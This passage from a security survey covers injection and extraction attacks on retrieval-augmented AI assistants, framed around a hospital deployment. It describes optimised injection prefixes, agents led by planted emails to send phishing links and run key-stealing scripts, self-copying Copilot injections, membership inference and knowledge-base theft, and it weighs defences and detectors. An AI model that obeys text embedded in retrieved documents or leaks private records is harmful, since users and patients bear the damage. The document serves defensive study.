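where Q is the target question, S is cosine similarity as before, and ∥ means that one text follows the other. The attacker can't see the document store or the parameters of any model. He can only send texts to the embedding model through its public interface and get vectors back.

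The search uses the cross-entropy method, an older technique for finding rare good solutions by repeated sampling. It begins with ten empty positions, each equally likely to hold any token. The attacker draws 5,000 random prefixes, scores them all, and keeps the best 1,000. He then updates the probability of each token v at each position:

new p(v) = 0.45 × old p(v) + 0.55 × (share of the best 1,000 with v in that position)

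Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each starts with a probability of 0.002%. If a token appears at a given position in just one of the best 1,000 prefixes, its probability at that position rises to about 0.056%, 28 times its starting value. Good tokens therefore become common within a few rounds. Thirty rounds take 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per target question with one of OpenAI's models.

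On seven of the 11 collections, a prefix of five to ten tokens put the command in the top five results almost every time. On MS-MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, prefixes of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time, and sometimes 90%. The abstract's claim of "near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks" is therefore slightly overstated, but the attack clearly requires few resources and usually works.

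The attack tended to succeed when the genuine documents matched the question less closely. On MS-MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. As with poisoning, questions that few documents cover are more exposed. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

The attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. A prefix built for a small Qwen model got into the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model. But prefixes built for OpenAI's model averaged 74% across all the models tested, so an operator gains only a little by keeping the choice secret. Rewording the user's question didn't help much either, because it lowered retrieval of the attacker's text by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and an attacker who optimised for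 several wordings at once recovered the loss.

Chang and colleagues got their near-perfect results with plain vector search. They didn't test rerankers or hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching. Many real systems use one or both, and either might discard a passage that opens with a string of loosely related words.

Most attackers face a lower barrier than "never retrieved" suggests, because the test command had no content on the subject of the question. A vendor who hides a line in a genuine repair report needs no optimised prefix. Questions about that scanner will bring up the report anyway, and the hidden line will come with it if it falls in the same passage. Repeating the question in front of the command, PoisonedRAG's black-box method, also worked well in the researchers' own tests on a mailbox. With GPT-4o, it put the malicious email in the top five every time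 in four of the five tests, and 56% of the time in the other.

### From a retrieved command to an action

Once retrieved, a single document containing the command made nearly all of the 11 open models answer "Yes" on nearly all the collections, often with a success rate close to 100%. Chang and colleagues counted only questions that the system hadn't already answered with "Yes". The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and none is recent.

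The mailbox tests used real emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and agents that could search the mail, send messages and run code. For each of ten questions, such as a request to summarise how deals get confirmed, the researchers added one malicious email. They then measured what the agents did:

| Intended result, with GPT-4o | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Email a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% |
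| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84% |
| Copy the attack itself into an outgoing email | 18% |
| Run a script that steals login keys, one agent | 2% |
| Run a script that steals login keys, several agents | 80% |

These rates are for the version that combined the optimised prefix with the user's question. GPT-4o refused overtly harmful code when it worked alone but readily sent emails, presumably because sending emails is an ordinary task. The jump from 2% to 80% is the most useful result for anyone who divides work among agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code received only a request from a trusted agent and never the email behind it. But they also changed the attack text between the two set-ups, which may explain some of the difference. The test used one person's mailbox, ten questions and a model that is now old.

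Based on the table, it seems more urgent for the hospital to limit what the assistant can do than to control what it reads. A nurse may notice a wrong answer but does not read the messages an agent sends on its own.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Most of the well-known cases are researchers' demonstrations, including EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that allowed a poisoned email to extract a company's data.

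Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, demonstrated an attack on the assistant of the Dutch bank bunq. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account and wrote instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the description with the other records, and the model followed the instructions. The customer then saw what looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The request was far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because it appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions.

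Retrieval was hardly a barrier here, because a request for recent transactions brings in all of them, whatever their text. An attacker could use a free-text field on a hospital form in the same way if the assistant retrieves a patient's latest records by date.

A crude injection triggered bunq's existing filters, but a carefully written one looked like ordinary transaction data when the filter examined it in isolation. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, the security company that bunq was working with, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that filters alone aren't enough. They also give no success rate. But a single working example shows that the route exists, and Blue41 and bunq confirmed together that the fix closed it.

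The Word case went less well for the defender. In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), the blogger Håkon Måløy described an attack that copies itself from one document to the next through Microsoft's Copilot. An employee uses an outside market analysis to write a financial report, unaware that the analysis contains hidden instructions. Copilot changes figures in the report and copies the instructions into it. When a colleague uses that report as a source, the same thing happens again, without the original document. Researchers had already shown self-copying prompts in email assistants in a 2024 project called Morris II.

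Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. A new editing feature blocked his original wording in April, but he got the attack working again with a different task on the same day he confirmed this. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day he reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, after 144 days of coordination, but withheld the exact prompts. The attack still worked at that point, and no robust fix was available.

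The two failed fixes are more worrying than the attack. The first blocked one wording of the attack and the second relied on a better model, but neither gave Copilot a reliable way to separate the user's request from the text of an attached file.

Hidden instructions can spread from one document to the next, which also weakens the usual advice to trust internal files more than external ones. A hospital report that a trusted employee wrote with an AI assistant's help might contain an outsider's instructions, and a record of who saved the file wouldn't reveal them.

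### What attackers have tried

Criminals have also started to use the technique. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* on a campaign that the security company Barracuda had analysed. Each email gave the human reader a locked attachment and its password, a common way to stop security software from inspecting the file. The email also contained hidden instructions that could make the reader's AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. A recipient who had overlooked the message might then open it because the assistant recommended it.

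The sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge a sender's reputation. Barracuda found that attackers often hide instructions in HTML comments, invisible text, encoded data or zero-width characters. A person reading the email can't see these instructions, but they may reach the model when software extracts the email's text.

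Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake urgent task to change a supplier's payment details, and a CV with hidden instructions for a screening tool to give the candidate ten out of ten. The hospital's accountants and personnel staff handle these kinds of document.

Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and there is no count of the people it deceived. The case is good evidence that attackers consider hidden instructions worth including, but it reveals little about how often they work. An operator judging the risk today has to rely mostly on laboratory success rates, which measure how often competent attackers succeed.

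### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can try to train the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Sizhe Chen and colleagues published two early methods in 2025. StruQ uses reserved markers to separate instructions from data, removes any copies of those markers from incoming documents, and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the trusted part. SecAlign gives the model prompts that contain an injection and trains it to prefer a reply that answers the user over one that obeys the attacker. Both methods change the model's parameters, so a hospital that rents a closed model can't apply them and depends on the vendor's training.

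This kind of training may protect less than it seems to. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested six snapshots of a model that had trained only on attacks arriving as follow-up messages in a chat. Such attacks succeeded 18% of the time, but the same attack strings succeeded 53% of the time when presented as retrieved documents. The model may treat a document as more authoritative than a chat message, although the researchers note that formatting and position changed too. Whatever the cause, a vendor's test results for chat are weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a retrieval system.

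Their own method, TRACER, trains the model on attacks in the form they will take in use. The model first solves a problem without interference. It then receives malicious content presented as a retrieved document, a tool's output or another agent's message, and answers again. The training rewards a correct second answer and sound reasoning, and penalises reasoning that drifts from the original when the new evidence is invalid. It also rewards the model for correcting itself when the new evidence is valid. Without this reward, the model could score well by ignoring every document, which would make it useless for RAG.

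On a small model with 3 billion parameters, TRACER reduced the success rate of attacks in retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1%. Rewarding only correct answers reduced it to 21.3%. With TRACER, the rate rose to 10.0% when the researchers reworded the attacks and to 23.8% when they designed attacks specifically against the defence. A model trained only on retrieved documents still failed about a quarter of the time when the attack came from a tool or another agent. Training on both documents and tool outputs gave the lowest average success rate across all four forms of attack, 13.9%.

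The task was school mathematics, and an attack counted as successful if the model had solved a problem and then changed to a wrong answer. The question contained everything the model needed, so the model could ignore the document and still answer correctly. A hospital assistant, however, has to find the answer in the documents. In a more relevant test, the retrieved document contained useful evidence as well as an injection. The injection overturned 13.8% of correct answers after training, compared with 58.1% before. That is a big improvement, but a success rate of about one in seven is still too high for an assistant that can send patient records.

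### How resistant the newest models are

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the company's own tests, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had slightly lower rates than Sol, at 3.32% and 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

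An outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan allows a rough comparison between developers. It uses about 1,800 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. These are the estimated chances that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
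| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison fell between 24% and 53%. The two companies used slightly different attacks and had different safeguards, so small gaps in the table mean little. The figures for Fable 5.1 are also one version old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November.

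Scores on a fixed list of attacks also go out of date. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gave its attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0%. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The article's headline referred to a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, in which no attack succeeded. In Anthropic's September browser test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of 110 scenarios with the extra safeguards off and in none with them on.

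A stronger attacker succeeds much more often. Gray Swan built an automated attacker that trains on the same 40 coding scenarios it later attacks, and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Probes that inspect incoming content for injected instructions lowered the success rate to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic rightly calls this test highly permissive, since a real attacker rarely gets to practise on the exact system he is targeting.

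Every successful attack went through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's safety filters flags a request as related to hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An operator should therefore find out which model answers, including when the usual one is busy or a filter flags the request.

A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If 0.21% of malicious emails succeeded, an attacker who sent one to each of 1,000 inboxes would succeed about twice. An attacker can also test wordings on their own account first and send only one that works. Måløy's self-copying document ran on GPT-5.6, which belongs to the same model family that resisted about 96–97% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests.

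The Gray Swan scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer control, where a successful attack causes a harmful action. They don't measure how often a hidden line in a repair report would slant a plain written answer, so a hospital would have to test that on its own documents. A hospital that keeps its data in a closed network, as Hokkaido's does, can't use the closed models at the top of the table and may have to accept one that follows hidden instructions more often.

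## Judging the risk from users who extract private documents

A hospital employee can misuse the assistant without planting anything in its documents, because its answers may contain information she has no right to see. In an extraction attack, a user asks questions meant to make the system reveal private documents or its own instructions. *LeakDojo* (2026) assumes that the attacker can ask only a limited number of questions. That limit greatly hinders an employee who wants the whole collection, but does little to stop her from getting one patient's diagnosis.

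### Learning about the system

The system prompt is the least ambitious target, and Yao and colleagues describe reconnaissance aimed at it. The attacker can tell the model to print its instructions, or search for effective wording on her own model and hope that it also works on the target. Outsiders have obtained the system prompts of Microsoft's Bing Chat and some custom versions of ChatGPT.

A leaked system prompt may do little harm by itself, but it can show an attacker where to look. If the hospital's prompt includes an instruction not to discuss salaries with doctors, the attacker learns that the store contains salaries and that perhaps only the model's compliance with that instruction protects them.

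A user can also work out what the store is about without seeing the prompt or sending a suspicious command. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked a retrieval system and an ordinary language model questions based on 20 random Wikipedia categories, then compared the answers. The differences came largely from the documents, so they pointed to the store's subject. For collections on medicine, Harry Potter and Pokémon, the inferred topics scored 0.79 to 1.00 for similarity to the real ones.

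### Testing whether a document is in the store

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether the store contains a particular document. Suppose a personnel manager has a copy of a letter referring a nurse to the hospital's psychiatric clinic. He already knows what the letter says, but if he can confirm that it is in the patient records, he also learns that the nurse probably became a patient.

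An attacker can infer whether the letter is in the store from the quality of the answers. If it is, a specific question about it will usually retrieve it, and the model will answer correctly. Otherwise, the model can only guess or reply that it has no answer. One correct answer could be luck, so the attacker asks several questions.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned this into a method called the Interrogation Attack, with 30 questions per document. Each question opens with a short description of the document's subject, which helps the retriever find it, and then asks for a yes or no about one detail. A separate language model reads the attacker's copy and supplies the correct answers. The score is

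(1/n) × Σᵢ ( 1[rᵢ = gᵢ] − λ × 1[rᵢ = "don't know"] )

where n is the number of questions, rᵢ is the system's reply, gᵢ is the correct answer and λ is a penalty for not knowing. A wrong answer scores zero, so "don't know" counts as stronger evidence that the document is absent. With λ = 0.5, a system that gets 27 of 30 questions right and doesn't know two scores (27 − 1)/30, or 0.87. One that gets 12 right and doesn't know 15 scores 0.15. The attacker sets the threshold using documents that she knows aren't in the store.

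On three collections of scientific and medical papers, with four small generators, the attack had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.995 and cost less than $0.02 per document. Results varied more at a fixed threshold. When the attacker accepted a 1% chance of wrongly naming an absent document, she identified 83–91% of the stored ones in the best cases but only 26–52% in a collection of COVID-19 papers. Naseh and colleagues found that the model could often answer questions about a paper that wasn't in the store. It can't do that for a private referral letter, so the hospital may be more exposed than the collections in these tests. But the researchers removed near-duplicates from their test, and hospital records repeat each other constantly. Similar records would make it harder to tell which letter is in the store, but they would hardly protect the nurse if they are all about her.

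*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of questions to five by asking open-ended ones. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, whereas a full answer may contain several details to check. The paper's method, MEntA, splits each answer into claims and uses a language-inference model to test whether the document implies them. Measuring similarity would be less reliable, because an answer based on other referral letters could resemble the target letter without containing its details. MEntA's AUROC reached 0.991, compared with 0.915 for the Interrogation Attack.

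Filters rarely catch either method, because the questions look like ordinary ones. When Naseh and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for attempts to probe the documents, it flagged 63–100% of the questions from six older attacks but only 1.2% of those from their own attack. GPT-4 caught about 6% of MEntA's questions. Mirabel, a detector that flags questions unusually similar to a single stored document, caught more, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it also flagged up to 88% of harmless questions. A hospital would probably get many false alarms too, since a doctor's legitimate question about one patient should closely match that patient's record.

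### Reading a chosen record or another department's files

An attacker who wants the contents of a record can build a question from two parts, much as a poisoner builds a planted text. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) call these parts information and command in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. The information, such as a patient's name and illness, makes the retriever fetch the record. The command tells the model to copy out the passages it has received.

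The success of an extraction command depends partly on its wording. In tests by Qi and colleagues, detailed copying instructions with several steps worked best. Simple commands worked less often when they began with an order to ignore earlier instructions, because that phrase tends to trigger the model's safety training. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied more text than two small open models, which Qi and colleagues attribute to their being better at following instructions. But when Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, tried RAG-Thief, an older attack with overt commands, on GPT-4o mini, it extracted nothing. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that a model that refuses one command will refuse another.

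A system can leak private data even when no one instructs it to. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that includes identifiable details of a patient in its answer to a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy. An attacker who provokes such answers on purpose still has to work out which sentences come from the private documents and which the model could have produced without them. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (2025) presents a method for this and reports extraction rates of over 91% in document stores on one subject and 83% in stores that mix several.

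Retrieving documents meant for another role is even simpler. The retriever doesn't check who is asking, so a doctor who wants to see the hospital's revenue can type the same question an accountant would. The question contains nothing malicious, so a filter that doesn't check the user's role has no basis for blocking it.

A permitted question can also retrieve passages the user is not allowed to see. If an accountant asks for December's total wages, the retriever may also return personnel files on individual salaries because they closely match the question. The model then has both the total and the individual salaries in its prompt, and may include a named nurse's pay in its answer.

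### Recovering the whole collection

Someone who wants to copy the hospital's knowledge base, perhaps to sell it or build a rival service, doesn't know what it contains, so she has to keep finding questions that bring up passages she hasn't seen. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) showed that a program using a freely available language model could do this automatically. Xu and colleagues list other attacks with the same aim, including *Spill the Beans*, which makes the model repeat its documents, and SECRET, which combines instructions to copy text with text that steers retrieval and text designed to get past the model's safeguards.

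The newest is SNAPRAG, from Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*. It starts with an arbitrary text and a command to copy the retrieved passages. The program then takes each stolen passage and replaces tokens in it so as to reduce

(1/|E|) × Σₑ cos(T, e)

where T is the embedding of the altered text, E is the set of embeddings that it should avoid, and cos is cosine similarity. E begins with the stolen passage itself, and each new question generated from that passage joins it. The next question therefore has to move away from all of them, which spreads the search across the store. The program sends the most distant questions first. It computes everything with its own embedding model, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the hospital uses.

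RAGCRAWLER, the attack in *Connect the Dots*, asks ordinary-looking questions and never tells the model to copy anything. It builds a graph of the things named in the answers and the relations between them, then looks for gaps. If the assistant has described the side effects of all but one of the drugs it mentions, a good next question is about the side effects of the remaining drug. Yao, Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who always chose the question expected to retrieve the most new documents would on average cover at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best possible strategy could. A real attacker can't calculate how many new documents to expect from a question, so RAGCRAWLER estimates this from how much the graph has grown.

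The IKEA attack, from *Silent Leaks*, also uses harmless-looking questions. It starts with keywords on the knowledge base's subject and avoids those that led to refusals or irrelevant answers. After each successful question, it moves to a keyword that is related to the answer but far from the question.

The headline results are hard to compare:

| Attack | Questions | Size of store | Share recovered | What counts as recovered |
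|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAPRAG | 1,000 or 2,000 | 1,000 | 69–97% | The stolen text overlaps substantially with the original |
| RAGCRAWLER | 1,000 | 1,000 | 67% on average | The retriever returned the document |
| IKEA, medical dialogues | 256 | About 112,000 | About 0.8% | The attack extracted knowledge from the document |

The last row is a calculation from the paper's figures and assumes that the store held the full dataset. Wang and colleagues write that IKEA "extracts over 91% of text chunks", but their measure divides the number of distinct documents extracted by the number of passages retrieved. With four passages per question, 256 questions retrieve 1,024 passages. At the reported efficiency of 0.87, about 891 of these were distinct dialogues. That is a lot for so few questions, but far less than 91% of the collection.

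By the same arithmetic, an attacker who asks n questions and gets k passages per question can reach at most a fraction nk/N of a store of N passages. In the RAGCRAWLER test, the retriever returned ten documents per question, so 1,000 questions could have covered the store ten times. The attack still missed a third of the store, which suggests that the main difficulty is that the retriever keeps returning the same documents.

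RAGCRAWLER's figure also overstates how much the attacker ends up with, because the model may use only one sentence of a document, or none of it. Substitute assistants that the researchers built from the stolen answers replied to only 38–53% of test questions. SNAPRAG's figure is closer to measuring what was actually stolen, although a passage can count as recovered with parts missing.

SNAPRAG needed between 208 and 997 questions to recover half of each 1,000-passage store. If that number grew in proportion to the store, recovering half of a hospital's 20,000 records would take roughly 4,200 to 20,000 questions. An employee typing by hand would need months or years, but a script could finish much sooner if the operator allowed it.

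Coşğun and colleagues repeated the test with Llama Guard, a general safety filter, checking both the prompt and the answer. SNAPRAG still recovered 51–96%. In the worst case for the attacker, the filter blocked 41% of her questions, but recovery fell only from 69% to 51%. A blocked question only used up one of her attempts, so an operator who merely refuses suspicious questions gives her little reason to stop.

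Retrieving more passages per question makes these attacks faster. On the COVID-19 papers, RAGCRAWLER's coverage after 1,000 questions was about 28% when the system retrieved five documents at a time and over 60% when it retrieved 20. Zou and colleagues found that retrieving more passages weakens poisoning, so changing this setting to reduce one risk increases the other.

The ranking of the attacks depends on the test. On a similar measure of efficiency, IKEA scored 58–87% in its inventors' experiments but averaged 24.5% in Qi and colleagues' benchmark. In that benchmark it came well behind DGEA, an older attack that sends unnatural strings of tokens and works well only if the attacker has the same embedding model as the retriever. When the system discarded passages with low similarity to the question, IKEA came first, at 31.3%. Its harmless-looking questions become worthwhile when the system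 is defended, since crude methods can do well against an undefended one.

### Questions that are harmless one at a time

Suppose the hospital's twelve surgical nurses together earned 96,000 yuan in November. One left at the end of the month, and the other eleven earned 87,500 yuan in December. An accountant is allowed to ask for both totals. If nobody else's pay changed, subtracting one from the other gives the salary of the nurse who left, 8,500 yuan, which only personnel staff should see. A filter that checks each question separately would allow both, because the accountant is permitted to see each total and neither answer contains the nurse's salary.

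Bulk extraction is similar, except that the harm comes from quantity. A doctor may reasonably ask how the hospital has treated a particular illness, but if she asks about every illness, she ends up with much of the hospital's clinical experience. RAGCRAWLER took 568 questions to reach 70% of a store of 1,000 medical dialogues. At 20 questions a day, that would take less than six working weeks.

When Yao, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the intent of RAGCRAWLER's questions, it flagged only 1.07% of them. They argue that the malicious pattern lies in the whole sequence of questions rather than in any one of them. Qi and colleagues tested a filter that rejects questions showing an intention to extract documents. It stopped most of the attacks that used copying commands but was ineffective against IKEA. Rewriting questions before retrieval can help the attacker. It raised RAGCRAWLER's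 average coverage from 69% to 74%, apparently because clearer questions retrieved a wider range of relevant documents.

A flag rate of 1.07% would still produce about 11 alarms over 1,000 questions. An operator who counted alarms per user might notice them, depending on how often honest users set off the same detector.

It is difficult to detect theft by examining a user's whole series of questions. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on sequences of questions from ordinary users and from three attacks, including IKEA. It recognised RAG-Thief and DGEA perfectly. Against IKEA, its AUROC was 0.76, and it caught 3% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector based on ControlNet caught none at that rate. A newly hired doctor may ask about a wide range of illnesses in her first month, so variety alone is weak evidence of theft. An attacker can also divide her questions among several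 accounts, so that no single account's history contains the whole series.

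## Screening documents before the model reads them

A planted document usually sits in the store for a while before it does harm, so the hospital has several chances to catch it. Staff or software can check the vendor's report when it arrives, after the system retrieves it, or while the model uses it to write an answer. Most of these checks assume something about what poison looks like or how much of it there is, and fail when that assumption is wrong.

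### Before a document enters the store

The simplest control is to decide who may add documents. The hospital could hold a vendor's upload in a queue until someone in logistics approves it, and leave public web pages out of the index. This works equally well against clumsy and well-written poisoned documents, because it doesn't depend on the text. It doesn't stop an insider, or a trusted employee whose AI assistant has copied an outsider's instructions into a report.

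A provenance record shows where a document came from, who changed it and when. Xu and colleagues describe two research systems that build on such records. D-RAG decentralises provenance and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers attaches cryptographic evidence of origin to the chain from source passage to answer. A digital signature can prove that the pharmacy issued a dosing notice and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the dose is right.

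Software can also remove text that human readers don't see. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions. Roughly 70% of them were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. An operator can exclude those with little effort by indexing only the visible text.

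Duplicate checks are also common at this stage. *POISONCRAFT* (2025), which presents a poisoning attack, tests one among other defences. The software computes a hash of each document, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and keeps one copy of each text. This only helps against an attacker who adds identical copies to the store. Changing one comma changes the hash, so an attacker can get past the check by having a language model write several versions of the text. An attacker who plants only one document never triggers it.

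### Text that looks unnatural

Early poison often contained strings of random characters, which a language model finds very surprising. Perplexity measures that surprise. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp( −(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(tᵢ) )

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 32 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. An operator can reject documents above some threshold at ingestion, or apply the test to retrieved passages. RAGuard, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), does the latter. It retrieves more passages than usual, so that genuine ones are more likely to be among them, and then filters the set by perplexity and by how similar the texts are.

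Perplexity filtering works poorly when a language model writes the poisoned text. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small, old language model. On Natural Questions, planted texts averaged 55 and genuine documents 32; on MS-MARCO, the averages were 65 and 45. But the two distributions overlapped so much that any threshold would either miss many planted texts or block many genuine ones. Mu and colleagues also consider perplexity largely ineffective against stealthy poison.

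*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) tests for a narrower sign, unlikely words that help a passage get retrieved. GMTP uses the retriever's gradients to find the words that contribute most to a passage's similarity score, hides them, and uses a second model to estimate how likely those words were in that position. The average probability was above 10% in genuine documents and below 1% in poisoned ones. Even for an attack designed to produce fluent text, it was mostly below 0.1%. This wide gap exists because the attackers had to insert odd words to get their passages retrieved. GMTP therefore suits attacks like Phantom, or the optimised prefixes that Chang and colleagues put in front of their commands. It should help much less against a vendor's false repair report, which needs no odd words because it is already about the scanner.

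Black-box PoisonedRAG leaves a more obvious trace because each planted text begins with the target question. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, built a filter that compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if the overlap is above 0.8. On Natural Questions, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 4% and took about eight milliseconds. They then reworded the question at the start of each planted text. On average, 4.97 of the five planted texts still ranked among the 50 retrieved passages, and the filter removed about one document per hundred questions.

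They recovered some of the loss with a slower check, in which a language model first answers the question from memory and then rejects passages that clearly contradict its answer. This cut the reworded attack's success rate from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The check also depends on the model being able to answer from memory. When Bin Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained on all ten and kept every document. It would do the same for most questions about the hospital's ledger.

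Keyword search may be safer than embedding-based retrieval. *RAGuard* (2026), which describes a different system also called RAGuard, tested poison designed to exploit embeddings against BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. The attack's success rate was zero with up to 20% of the store poisoned and 1.1% with 30%. But the experiment didn't include PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts contain every word of the question and would presumably rank well in a keyword search.

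### Poison that sticks together

An attacker who plants five texts for one question usually generates them in the same way, so their embeddings lie close together. *TrustRAG* (2025) uses K-means clustering to detect them. The algorithm places two centres among the retrieved passages, assigns each passage to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG treats an unusually dense group as suspicious and removes it.

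*SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies the same idea to the whole store before choosing the top k, and excludes documents clustered too tightly around a centre. This assumes that genuine documents vary more than poisoned ones. Many hospital documents don't, because staff fill in the same forms every month. December's income record probably resembles November's more than one planted text resembles another, so an operator would need to check how many genuine records such a filter removes.

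*GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves extra passages, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and prunes suspicious groups. It acknowledges the two main weaknesses of clustering: the pattern may be too weak to detect when the system retrieves only a few poisoned documents, and genuine documents that agree closely can look like a coordinated attack. An attacker using CorruptRAG can plant just one document, which leaves no cluster to detect.

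The number of retrieved passages matters too. One step in Bin Munir and colleagues' system clusters the passages and keeps the largest group. Attacks on the system succeeded 85–93% of the time with five passages per question, and 3–4% of the time with ten or more. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of grouping so few passages. Another cause may be that their software passes on the unfiltered passages when its filters reject all of them, which is likely when the attacker has planted all five. A hospital that installs any such filter should find out what it does when it rejects every passage. Refusing to answer is usually safer than answering from rejected documents.

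### Instructions and irrelevant text

Detectors of hidden instructions look for text that tries to command the model. Rai trained a small model, with about half a billion parameters, to read the user's question and the retrieved text together. The sentence "Delete all previous output" is harmless in a software manual but suspicious in a news article, so a detector needs to know the context. Rai compared it with other detectors on 659 test examples:

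| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rai's model | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Keyword rules | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% |

The comparison favours Rai's model, because the same language model generated its training examples and the test examples. None of these examples came from a specialised collection of medical, legal or financial documents, where genuine instructions are common. In a harder test, each sentence appeared once in a harmless context and once in a malicious one. Rai's model judged both correctly for 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's classifier.

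Rai's model caught only two of 300 texts from PoisonedRAG (0.7%), because it was trained to recognise instructions and these texts contain false facts but no instructions. The same model without that training caught 14%, which suggests that the training made it less likely to flag texts that contain no instructions.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, avoid having to recognise attacks at all. Their method splits the retrieved text into short spans of at least 50 characters and keeps only those most useful for the question. It looks for the set of spans C that maximises

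−½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4 × Var(C)

where s is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the chosen spans, and Var(C) measures how widely the spans are scattered around that average. The first term is an estimate of the mutual information between the question and the spans, meaning how much one tells about the other. At a similarity of 0.8 it is about 0.51, and at 0.2 it is only 0.02, so a span that has nothing to do with the question adds very little. The second term penalises spans that don't fit with the rest.

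With a small Llama model, using the first term alone left an average attack success rate of 12.0% over five kinds of injection, and using both terms reduced it to 0.5%. With a larger Llama model and no attack, filtering lowered accuracy only from 92.5% to 92.2%. When the attacker knew the method and wrote injections on the same subject as the document, the success rate was 4.8% on short texts and 23.2% on texts of about 4,000 words.

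The vendor's hidden instruction to add a link whenever anyone asks about scanners resembles this harder case because it is itself about scanners. MINE is also designed for ordinary sentences, and Phan and colleagues warn that it may not separate an injection from its surroundings in tables or other structured data, which hold much of what an accountant would ask about. The method isn't meant to detect false facts either, because a poisoned passage has to be relevant to the question to work.

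### Rerankers

Many operators already use a reranker to improve their search results, and it may also stop some poisoned passages. The retriever compares separate embeddings of the question and each passage. A reranker processes the two together, so it can detect when a passage repeats the question without answering it sensibly.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question. The retriever fetched 100 candidates, and a small reranker called MiniLM chose the best five. The researchers had tuned the reranker only on clean data, so it had never seen an attack. These are the success rates with Llama 3 8B as the generator:

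| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
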